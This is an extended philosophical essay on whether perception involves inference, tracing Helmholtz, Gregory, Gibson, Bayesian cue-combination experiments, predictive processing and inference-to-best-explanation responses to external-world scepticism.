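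The human figures are less reliable than the close agreement suggests, because calculating them requires assuming that the brain takes equally long to respond wherever the shock lands. Helmholtz noticed that fatigue and wandering attention slowed people's responses. The astronomer Adolphe Hirsch repeated the experiment with a better clock and got about 34 metres per second.

Even at Helmholtz's higher speed, a signal from the toe takes about a fortieth of a second to reach the brain, so his measurements refuted the idea that we feel a thing the moment it touches us. They also extended the time-lag argument to objects touching the body, but naive realists can answer it as they do for tomatoes and stars.

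### Signs in place of images

Helmholtz set out his mature theory in an 1878 address at the University of Berlin, translated as both *The Facts of Perception* and *The Facts in Perception*. He began with Müller's law and extended it to differences within a single sense. Red light mixed with greenish blue can look exactly the same shade of white as yellow mixed with ultramarine, as can many other mixtures. Apart from their effect on the eye, these mixtures have nothing in common that would explain the match. In hearing, no two chords of different notes sound exactly alike. If the ear worked like the eye, C and F together might sound the same as D and G.

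Helmholtz concluded that "our sensations are signs, not images" of their external causes. An image has to resemble its object in some respect, as a statue resembles a person in shape, but a sign needs only a regular connection with what it signifies. The same object under the same conditions must produce the same sign, so different signs always indicate different causes. Different causes can still produce the same sign, as when different mixtures of light all look white.

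Helmholtz insisted that sensations, though only signs, are not "empty appearances". If a kind of berry forms sugar and a red pigment at the same time as it ripens, a red look and a sweet taste will go together in berries of that kind. A person can learn this law without any sensation that resembles pigment or sugar. Helmholtz thought that signs were enough for science because science consists of such laws.

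Russell relied on nearly the same principle in 1927, so Newman's objection that a claim about structure alone has almost no content also threatens Helmholtz. Helmholtz had a partial answer in his earlier *Physiological Optics* (1867). Patton, in *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, quotes him as saying our perceptions can really agree with their causes in one respect, the order of events in time. This gives the theory some content, because if lightning and thunder cause two sensations, one after the other, we learn the order of their causes and not merely that some relation holds between them. However, according to Tracz's *Helmholtz on Perceptual Properties* (2018), the historian Gregor Schiemann thinks Helmholtz gave up even this agreement after 1870. If so, Newman's objection applies fully to the later theory, unless the idea of a cause can supply the missing content.

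### Learning to read the signs

Since signs do not resemble objects, a perceiver has to learn what they mean. Helmholtz compared this to learning a first language. A child hears sounds that have no natural connection with things and works out their meaning from examples. As an adult she understands sentences at once and without effort, though she no longer remembers the examples she learned from.

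He called the process unconscious inference and described it as a kind of syllogism. The major premise is a rule learned from experiences the perceiver has since forgotten, and the perceiver may never have put the rule into words. The minor premise is a new sensation, and the conclusion is a perception of some object. For example, if you feel a grain of sand under each of two fingers on a table, you suppose there are two grains. If you press the fingers together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may give you the same sensations, but you suppose there is one grain because you know how your fingers are positioned.

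Helmholtz thought that we learn even the layout of space in this way. He imagined a man with no experience who finds that his sensations change when he moves his eyes or hands, and change back when he reverses the movement. At any moment the man has only some of these sensations, but he discovers that he could have any of the others by making the right movement. He concludes that the things he could sense are all there at once, side by side. When his sensations change in ways he can neither cause nor undo by moving, he learns to distinguish objects from himself. Each movement is an experiment that tests whether he has understood how things are arranged.

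As evidence, Helmholtz pointed to people born blind who gained their sight through an operation. They could not tell a circle from a square by looking until they had touched them. Newborn animals were harder for him to explain, because many move surely from the start. He admitted that he did not know what guides them, but noted that a human baby needs several days to learn which way to turn its head towards the breast.

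The physiologist Ewald Hering thought that the ability to see a single scene in depth is inborn, even if it takes time to mature. He and Helmholtz largely agreed on the experimental results but explained them differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hering objected strongly to Helmholtz's sign theory and held that we have direct access to real objects. Anyone who thinks that nineteenth-century physiology refuted direct realism has to explain how a leading physiologist of the time could accept its results and remain a direct realist.

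By 1878 Helmholtz had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference" because he did not want readers to confuse his idea with an obscure one of Schopenhauer's. He kept the theory itself. He thought that the elementary processes it described were the basis of all thinking, although they lacked the certainty and refinement of scientific reasoning.

### Realism as a hypothesis

Helmholtz did not think any of this proved that a material world exists. A man who dreams of pushing a boat off from the shore seems to act and then see the results, but both are in his mind. If everything in a dream followed the laws of nature, Helmholtz said, the only difference between dreaming and waking would be that a person who is awake can break off the series of impressions. He could not see how to refute someone who held that all of life was such a dream, though he thought the view improbable and unsatisfying.

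He preferred what he called the realistic hypothesis, that the material world exists independently of our ideas. He said it was the simplest hypothesis available, a very useful guide to action, and confirmed in an extraordinary number of cases. But he refused to treat it as more than "an exceedingly useful and practical hypothesis". In his view, only the regularities in our experience were facts free of hypothesis.

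Helmholtz's appeal to confirmation is the weakest part of his argument, because he also said that an idealist can describe the same regularities: we perceive things *as if* there were a material world. Experience therefore cannot decide between realism and idealism, so his remaining reasons for preferring realism are its simplicity and usefulness. He did not explain why a simpler hypothesis should be more likely to be true, and an idealist who talks as if there were material objects can act just as successfully.

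Helmholtz thought that even science rested on an assumption he could not prove, namely that nature follows laws. We have to assume this to look for explanations at all, and any argument from past successes to future ones already takes it for granted. He quoted the proverb "Have faith and keep on!", and his only justification was that the assumption had worked so far.

### What Helmholtz thought we perceive

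Scholars disagree about how much this theory lets us know about the external world. Hatfield thinks Helmholtz changed his mind. Until at least 1855, Helmholtz believed we could infer that the causes of our sensations really are arranged in space. By 1867 he claimed only that these causes exist and that relations in our experience mirror relations among them, which makes him a structural realist.

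Hatfield reads Helmholtz's 1878 address as allowing two positions. A scientist may stop at regularities among experiences, or may also suppose that something lasting lies behind them. Helmholtz called this something *das Wirkliche* ("the actual") because the word is related to the German verb for "act" and implies nothing about what the acting thing is made of. Hatfield had earlier read the address as a retreat to regularities alone. Michael Heidelberger goes further in that direction and regards Helmholtz as an idealist of sorts.

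A separate dispute concerns colours and other properties we seem to perceive in things. In the 1878 address, Helmholtz said that the qualities of our sensations "belong only to our nervous system", although objects appear to have them. Many interpreters take him to mean that we perceive only properties of our own mental states. Tracz rejects this subjectivist reading, arguing that Helmholtz distinguished the quality of a colour sensation from the colour of an object, and took the object's colour to be a relation between the object and a perceiver's eyes.

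The best evidence for Tracz's reading is what Helmholtz wrote about cinnabar, a bright red mineral. To someone who can't see red, cinnabar looks black or dark greyish yellow. Helmholtz said that this sensation is as correct as anyone else's, and that black is as much a property of cinnabar for such eyes as red is for most people's. A subjectivist would have to say that cinnabar has no colour at all. Helmholtz thought that properties in general work this way. For example, calling salt soluble describes how it behaves in a liquid such as water.

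Tracz and Hatfield could both be right, because Tracz is concerned with what colours are and Hatfield with what we can know about the causes of experience. But Tracz's reading makes Helmholtz a less useful ally for critics of naive realism. If being red is a matter of how cinnabar affects eyes like ours, a person who sees that it is red is right about the mineral. A naive realist like Logue, who already holds that the visual system contributes to what seeing is like, could accept much of this. She would still reject Helmholtz's view that we perceive the mineral only by interpreting signs.

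### Whether naive realism lost

Evidence has refuted the theories that vision works by rays from the eye, that objects stamp copies of themselves on the nerves, and that nerve signals take no time. But these theories were about how seeing happens, so a contemporary naive realist can accept Kepler's account of the retinal image, Müller's law and Helmholtz's measurements of nerve speed as discoveries about the process that puts a person in perceptual contact with an object.

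Naive realism in Russell's sense, the view that objects have the very qualities we experience, became harder to defend. If quite different mixtures of light look the same white, and a blow to the eye can produce a sensation of light, the experience of colour depends heavily on the perceiver. This makes it hard to believe that seeing a colour simply reveals a quality the object already had, though it doesn't quite refute the belief. Keith Allen, for instance, can say that a tomato has a basic quality of redness that many kinds of light allow us to see, and that a person who sees flashes after a blow is not seeing anything's colour.

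The argument also depends on a more orderly sequence of theories than the one that occurred. Ibn al-Haytham gave inference a role in vision but still treated colour as a property of the object. Kepler treated the image, previously considered a construct of the mind, as something that could be projected onto paper. Wundt's own history counts against a steady retreat. He thought theories had moved from objective to subjective repeatedly, so objective theories must have come back each time.

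An inferential realist can make a better argument from the same history by adapting Ibn al-Haytham's case against visual rays. He rejected the rays because the air already carried light to the eye, so they weren't needed to explain vision. Similarly, light, retinas and nerves now explain so much about why the woman's experience is as it is that we may not need the claim that the tomato is part of it. Naive realists can reply that this claim was never meant to explain how anything gets from the tomato to her brain. They can say the tomato is part of her experience even if that process is fully explained, just as a wall is part of a car crash even if the forces are fully explained.

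This reply is fair, but it works only if an experience has things outside the head as parts, as a crash does, rather than merely depending on them as causes, as a headache does. Müller's example of the struck eye raises the same difficulty for naive realists as a hallucination does, and disjunctivists can give the same reply to both. The historical record does not settle whether that reply is right.

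## Whether the brain's inferences count as inference

Many vision scientists still agree with Helmholtz that perception depends on unconscious inference, and they now describe the inferences with equations. An inferential realist could take this as scientific support, though the scientific theory and the philosophical one may have little in common beyond the word "inference".

### One image, many scenes

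Vision scientists talk about inference because the light that reaches an eye fits many different scenes. From one metre away, a tomato 7 centimetres wide takes up about 4 degrees of the visual field. A melon 14 centimetres wide does the same from two metres. The angle depends only on the ratio of width to distance, so nobody could work out either from the angle alone. Brightness is ambiguous too, since a white card that reflects 80 per cent of 100 units of light sends out 80 units, and so does a grey card that reflects 20 per cent of 400 units.

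The woman in her kitchen nevertheless sees a tomato of a definite size and colour. Something besides the image on one retina at one moment must help determine what she sees. It could be information stored in her brain, such as how big tomatoes usually are, or more light that reaches her eyes over time as she moves. The British psychologist Richard Gregory emphasised stored information, and the American psychologist James J. Gibson thought the light was enough.

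### Perceptions as hypotheses

Gregory argued in "Perceptions as Hypotheses" (1980, reprinted in Noe and Thompson's 2002 anthology *Vision and Mind*) that perceptions are essentially like the predictive hypotheses of science. A physiologist can measure nerve signals in physical units, but the signals are data only for a system that has the code and, usually, some context. An engineer who sees a voltmeter's needle move learns little unless she knows which part of the circuit it is measuring.

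A hypothesis goes beyond the data. When a scientist draws a smooth curve through scattered readings, the curve may not touch any of them, yet she uses it to fill the gaps and predict new readings. Gregory thought perceptions work the same way. Our eyes can't signal that a tomato is soft, but seeing one prepares the hand for something soft.

*Knowledge in perception and illusion* (Gregory, 1997) describes how the inside of a hollow mask, seen from more than about a metre away, looks like an ordinary face with its nose towards the viewer. This happens even with both eyes open, although the difference between the two eyes' images indicates that the mask is hollow. The effect is strongest for a typical face and weaker when the mask is upside down. Gregory concluded that knowledge about faces, which are almost never hollow, outweighs the signals from the eyes. Horace Barlow preferred to explain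 such effects by regularities in the signals themselves. The weaker effect with an upside-down mask seems to favour Gregory's explanation, since turning a mask over leaves it just as hollow but makes it less like the faces we usually see.

People who know that the mask is hollow still see it bulge outwards. Gregory inferred that the knowledge used in perception is largely separate from the knowledge a person can state. He thought this separation was useful because perception has to be fast, and because people whose beliefs determined what they saw would fail to see anything unexpected.

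That is sensible, but it weakens his comparison with science. A scientist who learns that her hypothesis is false can give it up. Someone looking at the mask also gives up any belief that there is a normal face in front of her, but her experience stays the same. If her visual system has drawn a conclusion, she has not drawn it herself. Gregory admitted another weakness, that philosophers and scientists don't agree on what a hypothesis is.

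### Gibson and the moving observer

Gibson thought the problem of ambiguous images came from imagining a motionless eye. When a woman walks towards her kitchen door, everything in view streams outwards from the point she is heading for, and if she backs away, everything streams inwards. Gibson called these patterns optic flow. *The Senses Considered as One Perceptual System* (2024) explains that the information about her movement is only in the pattern as a whole, not in the motion of any single bit of texture.

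The time before a collision is a good example of what a perceiver can get from such patterns. Suppose a ball of width s is coming straight at the woman from distance d at a constant speed v. The angle it takes up is roughly s/d, and that angle grows at a rate of roughly sv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

(s/d) ÷ (sv/d²) = d/v,

which is the time left before the ball arrives. If the ball takes up 4 degrees and the angle is growing by 2 degrees a second, it will arrive in about two seconds. The woman can duck in time without knowing its size, distance or speed.

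Gibson said that a pattern of light "specifies" an arrangement of things when the laws of optics link the pattern to that arrangement alone. A perceiver then only has to pick up the pattern, without inferring anything or consulting memory. He thought we perceive above all what he called affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer an animal, such as the edibility of a tomato.

In a paper in the same anthology, Gibson also complained that rival theories rest on the mistake of treating seeing as looking at a picture, although there is "no little man" in the brain to look at the retinal image. His own theory, he wrote, supports direct realism and our feeling that we can trust our senses. He was right about the little man, but Gregory's theory doesn't need one. A camera's autofocus uses the image on its sensor without looking at it, and a visual system could use the retinal image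 similarly.

### What the light specifies

Gibson's critics replied that he had left out the work a perceiver's nervous system has to do. Ullman, in *Against Direct Perception* (1980), contrasted Gibson's theory with the idea, central to cognitive science, that mental processes are computations over internal representations. On that view, even using optic flow requires computation, because the visual system has to compare motions in different parts of the scene to find the point from which everything streams outwards. "Picking up" the point just means having made that comparison.

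Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) raised a different objection to Gibson in *How direct is visual perception?*. Suppose someone asks how people recognise shoes. All shoes share the property of being a shoe, so a Gibsonian could answer that people pick up that property. The art historian Bernard Berenson could tell just by looking that Leonardo da Vinci had painted a certain picture, and a Gibsonian could likewise say that he picked up the property of being a Leonardo. These answers explain nothing, so Gibson has to limit what perceivers can pick up.

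Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed an experimental test of what the eyes can detect without inference, which was to separate the light from the layout of the room that normally goes with it. People see objects when a hologram reproduces the light without the objects, and they see nothing when the lamps are switched off, though the objects are still there. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the eyes detect only properties of light and that people infer the layout of the room from them. They added that people have usually sampled only some of the available light, so they also have to infer what a longer look would show.

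Gibson's defenders say that a longer look is nearly always available, and that perceiving is an ongoing activity rather than a judgment based on one glimpse. This is a fair answer about sampling, since the woman can walk round her kitchen, but it helps less with the hologram. The ball has the same problem, because a balloon that inflates without moving also takes up a growing visual angle. The pattern specifies a collision only if the object isn't expanding, which the pattern doesn't guarantee.

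Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn show less than they claim. Their experiments establish that light is a necessary link between the room and the perceiver. To conclude that perception involves inference, they also need an assumption they say Gibson shares, that only pickup and inference could produce perceptual knowledge. Their argument doesn't rule out a third process that gets someone from the light to knowledge of the tomato. When the woman talks to her husband on the telephone, she hears him only because of electrical signals in the line, but the signals are not her evidence that he is speaking.

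### Ecological psychology now

Gibson's followers, who call themselves ecological psychologists, have continued to develop his theory. Raja and Sanches de Oliveira, in *Two Species of Realism*, defend it by denying that basic perceptual states can be true or false. They compare a perceiver to a radio, which can succeed or fail at tuning in to a station, though its tuning can't be true or false. They also separate perceiving from judging. A goat on a cliff can perceive where it could jump without having the concept of a cliff, let alone judging that this cliff is jumpable. People do make judgements about what they see, but judging is a further activity that perception informs.

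Raja and Sanches de Oliveira think that inferential theories lead to anti-realism, because a model constructed in the brain always involves some degree of fiction. This seems too quick, since a detective can construct an account of a crime from scraps of evidence and get it right. Their separation of perceiving from judging also leaves them with something to explain. The woman's belief that there is a tomato on the counter is a judgement, so it can be false. If her basic perceptual state is neither true nor false, they have to explain how it gives her a reason for that judgement rather than another. A perfectly tuned radio can also mislead, because it may be picking up a hoaxer broadcasting on the station's frequency.

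Favela and Anthony Chemero argue that illusions stop being a problem for direct realism once we consider how perception and action work together. Many illusions do disappear when people move around or reach out, but Gregory's mask is a harder case. When a viewer walks past it, its nearer and farther parts move across her view in the reverse of the order she would expect for a normal face, so she sees the face turn although the mask is still. Moving has given her more information but also a second illusion. She can get rid of both illusions by going closer, so Favela and Chemero are right that exploring helps, though it doesn't always do so.

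Norman (2002) attempts to reconcile Gregory's and Gibson's approaches by drawing on the anatomy of vision. From the early visual cortex, a ventral pathway runs along the underside of the brain and contributes to conscious recognition, while a dorsal pathway runs towards the top and helps to guide movement. If perception means conscious awareness, as it does for theorists like Gregory, the dorsal pathway hardly takes part in it. Norman prefers a broader definition that includes unconscious effects of stimulation on behaviour, so that both approaches can describe perception. His proposal is plausible for catching balls and climbing stairs. But beliefs about tomatoes depend heavily on recognising things, and recognition seems especially hard to explain without stored knowledge. Gregory asks how anyone could recognise a telephone without having learned about telephones, and Gibson's theory has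 no clear answer.

### Weighing sight against touch

The most precise case for inference in perception comes from experiments on how people combine information from different sources. Suppose the woman looks at a ridge on a block of wood while pinching the ridge between finger and thumb. Each sense gives an estimate of the ridge's height, and each estimate varies a little from one occasion to the next. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and she has no prior expectation about the height, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of the two estimates. Each estimate's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

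| | Estimate | Standard deviation | 1 ÷ variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 50 mm | 1 mm | 1 | 0.8 |
| Touch | 53 mm | 2 mm | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Combined | 50.6 mm | 0.89 mm | 1.25 | |

The combined estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 53 = 50.6 mm. Its standard deviation is 1 ÷ √1.25, or about 0.89 mm, so using both senses is more precise than using the better one alone. A person who relied on sight alone would lose this advantage. So would a person who weighted both senses equally, because her standard deviation would be about 1.12 mm.

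Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested whether people do this. They first measured how precisely each participant judged a ridge's height by sight alone and by touch alone, and used this to calculate how the participant should weight the two senses. They also added noise to the visual display to make sight less reliable. When participants could both see and feel the ridge, their judgements were very close to the predictions. They relied mostly on vision when the display was clear, and shifted towards touch as it got noisier. This result explains why older experiments had often found that vision dominates touch, since vision is usually the more precise of the two.

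People don't always follow the rule. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) found that precision was close to the best possible when the seen and felt objects were in the same place, but got worse when they were apart. It is reasonable to depart from simple averaging in that case, since signals from different places probably come from different things. The size of a disagreement matters for the same reason. With the standard deviations in the table, the two senses should typically differ by about 2.2 mm, so a difference of 3 mm is not unusual, but one of 12 mm would be more than five standard deviations. The woman would then do better to conclude that she was looking at one ridge and touching another than to average two estimates and get a result that fits neither.

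The size-weight illusion is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. Gregory's explanation is that we know larger things are usually heavier, so we set our muscles for a light load when we lift the smaller object, and its weight surprises us. But a perceiver who used Bayes' rule to combine that knowledge with the feeling in her arm should judge the *larger* object to be slightly heavier. A modeller could try other prior assumptions, for instance about density, but the more freely modellers choose their assumptions, the less we can learn about the brain from a good fit.

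### Whether springs infer

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the brain is inferring. Two springs of negligible resting length, one four times as stiff as the other, can be hooked to the same pointer. If the other end of the stiff spring is fixed at the 50 mm mark on a ruler and that of the weak one at 53 mm, the pointer settles at 50.6 mm. This is the Bayesian answer, but no one would say that the springs inferred it from evidence.

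A Bayesian model usually specifies which answer a system should reach but leaves open how the system reaches it. This matters when scientists attribute assumptions to vision. A shaded disc that is lighter at the top tends to look like a bump, and one that is darker at the top tends to look like a dent, which is how bumps and dents would be shaded if light came from above. The brain might store the information that light comes from above and use it as a premise. It might also have developed to respond this way without any state that represents where light comes from, just as a fish's shape suits water without representing anything about water.

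A good reply to the springs example is that springs do only one thing, while a person who has seen and felt a ridge can use what she learned to grasp it, describe it or compare it with another a minute later. If her brain contains states that stand for the ridge's height and for how uncertain that height is, and it uses the same states in many tasks, then calling them premises helps explain what she can do. Whether the brain does this has to be settled case by case.

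Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, found that people who combine sight and touch can still access what each sense indicated, but that they lose the separate information when they combine two visual cues, such as the difference between the two eyes' images and the way a surface's texture shrinks with distance. In the visual case, even if the brain uses premises, the person who ends up with the conclusion can't consult them.

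### Behind the veil, or not

Predictive processing extends the idea of inference to everything the brain does. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and tries to reduce the difference. In *Models, Brains, and Scientific Realism*, Sterpetti describes the theory as a continuation of Helmholtz's and Gregory's work and says it has also attracted the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark.

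In the ridge example, suppose the brain's current estimate is 50 mm, so it predicts that touch will also indicate 50 mm. Touch indicates 53 mm, an error of 3 mm. Because touch is the less reliable source, the brain corrects its estimate by only a fifth of the error, to 50.6 mm, the same answer as before. According to predictive processing, the brain makes corrections like this all the time and at many levels. A person can also reduce the error by acting, for example by moving her hand to where she expects the ridge to be.

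Hohwy argues that if perception works like this, the mind is secluded from the world. The brain can compare its predictions with its input, but it can't compare either of them with the tomato. Independent evidence, he writes, "would require us to crawl outside of our own brains". He compares the brain's position to having rain samples and their average without having access to the rainfall. He thinks we have to accept this picture to explain phenomena such as binocular rivalry. If an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, the viewer sees them alternately, although the input doesn't change. Hohwy calls the process inference to the best explanation, which makes him sound very much like an inferential realist.

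Clark accepts most of the same science but denies that the mind is secluded from the world. He sees no worrying barrier between the two because evolution and learning have linked our brains tightly to our surroundings. He says that we perceive "the world", not the brain's best hypothesis.

Sterpetti sides with Hohwy and thinks the theory conflicts with scientific realism, because we could never check that a model corresponds to a mind-independent world. He points out that a prediction could keep matching the input after something outside had changed, if the change was too small for our senses to detect.

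Hohwy is right that a brain can never compare its model directly with a tomato. But a farmer with a rain gauge also has only samples, and she can still know that it rained in the night. Physicists learned about electrons from samples too. So although we can't check the model by direct comparison, it doesn't follow that the model is wrong or that we don't know it is right. Sterpetti's conclusion about science therefore goes too far.

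Clark's reply also has a gap. A reliable causal link may well allow the woman to perceive the tomato, in the ordinary sense of "perceive". But a brain in a vat has reliable causal links to a computer, and Clark has not ruled out that the woman needs a reason to think her own links are to tomatoes. An inferential realist can agree with Hohwy that the world lies beyond our evidence and with Clark that we still know about it. But neither Hohwy nor Clark has shown that the woman needs an argument for the tomato's existence before she may believe in it.

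### From the brain to the person

A defender of inferential realism might try to get there as follows:

1. The woman's visual system infers that there is a tomato from signals in her retina and stored assumptions.
2. So her belief that there is a tomato is the conclusion of an inference.
3. A person is justified in believing the conclusion of an inference only if she is justified in believing its premises.
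4. So her belief in the tomato depends for its justification on other beliefs.

This argument uses "inference" in two senses. The rule about premises is plausible for a person's own reasoning, such as the woman's conclusion that her husband has been to the market. But her visual system works from firing rates and small differences between two retinal images. She has no beliefs about these, and if Hillis and colleagues are right, she couldn't recover some of this information even if she tried. If the rule applied to the visual system's inputs, nobody ignorant of physiology would be justified in believing anything they saw.

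Such premises also wouldn't help inferential realists, who need premises about how things seem to the woman. How things seem to her is the output of the visual system's computation rather than a premise in it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, who defended inference in perception against Gibson, distinguished what causes perceptual judgements from what justifies them. They thought that inference to the best explanation usually does determine whether our beliefs are justified, but that psychologists study only the causes. The causes run inwards from the sense organs, while justification runs "in every which way", because it depends on how well a person's beliefs fit together.

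They also thought Gibson's theory had no consequences for scepticism, because a sceptic can grant that accurate perception is direct and still doubt that any perception is accurate. So Gibson's success wouldn't refute inferential realism, and Gregory's wouldn't establish it.

Griffiths (2016) draws a similar distinction in *An argument against the conjunction of direct realism and the standard causal picture*. He argues that we can't be directly aware of objects themselves if perceiving is the last event in a causal chain of the kind science describes. He thinks neither Gregory's kind of science nor Gibson's supports a view that is both direct and fully realist. But his argument is about awareness, and he allows that facts about causal chains may be irrelevant to whether perceptual beliefs have immediate justification. Pryor could keep his account of justification even if Griffiths is right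 about awareness.

A better argument for applying the word "inference" to the person as well as the brain starts from cases like that of Jill, whose fear made Jack look angry to her. Susanna Siegel has argued that experiences can be rational or irrational, because fears and expectations can shape them much as they shape beliefs. If she is right, a belief might be more or less justified depending on how well the process that produced it weighed the evidence.

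Even so, inferential realists would need to show that the woman's belief in the tomato needs support from her other beliefs. If a process in her brain can make that belief more or less justified, it does so whether or not she has any beliefs about the process or its premises. Her belief could then depend on how well her brain had weighed the evidence without needing support from anything else she believes.

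## Whether the inference defeats scepticism

If the woman's belief about her tomato needs support from beliefs about her experience, inferential realists need an argument from the experience to the tomato. The argument can't rely on anything she has learned by looking, since that would assume what they want to show. Reid thought nobody had such an argument and that anyone who needed one would end up a sceptic.

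### The sceptic's argument

Lyons sets out the traditional sceptical argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The sceptic claims that only appearances are directly present to the mind, and infers that we need a good reason to trust them. The sceptic then claims that we have no such reason, and concludes that our perceptual beliefs are unjustified.

Idealists and naive realists deny that only appearances are directly present to us. Dogmatists deny that we need a reason to trust appearances. Inferential realists agree with the sceptic that we do, so they have to show that we have one.

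Richard Fumerton gives a reason for agreeing with the sceptic here that doesn't depend on what is directly present to the mind. A tarot reading can't justify someone's belief that a friend will soon die unless they are justified in believing that tarot cards foretell the future. If all evidence works like this, and the woman's evidence that there is a tomato is how things appear, she needs to be justified in believing that appearances are a guide to whether there is one. Lyons thinks it is an open question whether every inference works like the tarot example.

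We can't test the senses without using them. For example, neuroscientists can't yet give anyone a convincing hallucination of a whole kitchen, but we know this only because we have read or heard about their work.

Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, argues that it is hard to find a sensible rule that lets us simply dismiss sceptical hypotheses. He imagines that Duke has taken a pill from one of two bottles, one of aspirin and one of LSD, and can't remember which. Duke then seems to see a rabbit. If he may dismiss the possibility that he is hallucinating, he may conclude that he took the aspirin, although he has no evidence about which bottle he opened. A dogmatist can reply that Duke's memory of the two bottles defeats his justification. Someone could also limit the rule to hypotheses on which *all* our experience is misleading, but Vogel objects that this declares such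 hypotheses unacceptable without explaining what is wrong with them. He thinks we should treat scepticism like any other case in which several theories fit the same data, and ask which explains the data best.

### Russell's hungry cat

Russell argued in 1912 that the real world is the simplest explanation of our experience. His example, which Carter quotes, is a cat that he sees first in one part of a room and later in another. If the cat is real, it walked across the room while he wasn't looking. If it is only a series of sense-data, it came into existence again in a new place. The cat also gets hungry between meals, which is easy to understand if it exists all day but very odd if it exists only when someone sees it. And if the cat is only sense-data, it can't be hungry at all, because a patch of colour can't be hungry.

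Laurence BonJour developed this argument in the 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that Lyons later rewrote. When the woman walks from her kitchen to the front door, she has a series of overlapping views, and when she walks back she has them in reverse. She can also leave by the back door and reach the front door through a different series of views. But these series are full of gaps, because she blinks, turns her head or walks down the hall in the dark. BonJour suggests that our experience is orderly enough to need an explanation, but too patchy for the order to belong to experience itself. The natural explanation is that we come across parts of a larger and more stable order outside us.

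Russell's and BonJour's arguments are good against phenomenalists, who think there is nothing behind our experience, but much less effective against the hypothesis that a computer produces it. A programmer could give Russell's cat a file that records its position and a number for its hunger, and have the computer update both while nobody is looking. Vogel concedes that a sceptic can copy the whole structure of the realist's explanation in this way, replacing each object with a file and each physical cause with a step in the program. If the two explanations have the same structure, neither can be structurally simpler.

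### Two things in one place

Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, looks for a difference in what exists under the two hypotheses. Suppose you seem to see a hyacinth beside your door. Under the computer hypothesis, there is a file about a hyacinth, and some physical property of the file stands in for the hyacinth's location. Vogel calls this property a pseudo-location. It might consist of three coordinates written in the file.

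Vogel takes it to be a necessary truth that two physical objects can't be in the same place at the same time, so realists don't have to explain it. But two computer files could easily contain the same three coordinates. To explain why we never see a hyacinth and a doorstep in the same place, the sceptic has to add a rule that no two files may have the same coordinates. The computer hypothesis therefore either needs an extra rule, which makes it less simple than realism, or explains less than realism does.

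Carter objects that Vogel's necessary truth is a discovery of physics. Physicists divide particles into fermions, such as electrons, and bosons, such as the photons that make up light. Carter says that no two fermions can be in the same place, which we know from experiments that confirmed Pauli's exclusion principle. He adds that the principle doesn't apply to bosons. He concludes that Vogel has assumed knowledge of the external world without justification.

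The physics needs a correction, since Pauli's principle forbids two electrons to share a quantum state, not a place. In a helium atom, two electrons with opposite spins occupy the same orbital. Discovering something by experiment also doesn't show that it could have been otherwise. Chemists discovered by experiment that water is H₂O, and many philosophers think water could not have been anything else. Bosons such as photons give Carter a better argument, because two beams of light can cross. Vogel could say that light isn't an object in his sense, but we can easily conceive of two lumps of matter that pass through each other. If such lumps are possible, realists also need a law to explain why tables and tomatoes don't behave like that, so each side has one rule and Vogel's advantage disappears.

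Carter's charge that Vogel assumes what he has to prove is less convincing. Vogel makes the exclusion of one object by another part of the hypothesis he wants to support, not part of the experience it is supposed to explain. Anyone proposing a hypothesis may include any laws, as long as she counts them when judging its simplicity.

Vogel also has an example that particle physics doesn't affect. No side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined, so if it is 3 metres from the kitchen to the hall and 4 from the hall to the garden, it can't be more than 7 from the kitchen to the garden. A computer that stored every distance as a separate number would need a rule to keep the numbers consistent, but one that stored positions and calculated the distances with Pythagoras's theorem would never break the rule. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, similarly argues that if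 an evil demon produces our experiences by imagining a space, the geometry of that space is as necessary as the geometry of a real one. Kevin McCain replied on Vogel's behalf that the demon still has to choose this plan and stick to it. But as Hasan says, realists also have to suppose that the world has a certain spatial arrangement and keeps it.

Gifford (2013) objects in *Skepticism and elegance* that Vogel ignores the gap between an object's having certain properties and its appearing to have them. For example, the roundness of a tomato doesn't by itself explain why the tomato looks round. Gifford thinks this defeats the whole strategy, and that if the strategy did work, it would remove doubts we ought to keep. McCain rejects both criticisms. A realist does need to connect tomatoes with appearances, but the sceptic also has a connection to explain. If the woman is a brain in a vat, something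 still has to connect her brain activity with how things look to her, and the same thing could connect them if she is standing in her kitchen. The gap is then equally a problem for both hypotheses. It is more of a problem for the realist when the rival hypothesis is a demon who puts experiences directly into her mind, because that hypothesis doesn't have to connect brain activity with appearances.

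### Plates, boxes and trains

Hasan's own argument starts from the flat shapes that things occupy in our visual field. He claims only that we can notice these shapes in experience, not that experience itself is flat. A tree may look solid and distant, but its outline still fills a certain part of the visual field.

When a woman looks straight down at a round plate, it fills a circular patch of her visual field. If she moves so that her line of sight tilts by an angle θ, the patch narrows to an ellipse. If the plate is small compared with its distance from her, the ellipse's short axis is about cos θ times its long axis.

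| Tilt | Plate: shorter side ÷ longer side | Ball: shorter side ÷ longer side |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 1.00 |

A perceiver can't infer much about an object's shape from a single glimpse, since a plate, an egg and an oval tray can all produce the same ellipse, but she can infer a great deal from a series of glimpses. If she viewed a plate from a random direction, every ratio of the ellipse's width to its length between 0 and 1 would be equally likely, so the plate would look nearly circular (a ratio above 0.95) from only 5 per cent of directions. A ball would look circular from all of them. A nearly circular patch is therefore 20 times more likely if the object is a ball than if it is a plate. If the patch then narrows as she moves, the object can't be a ball.

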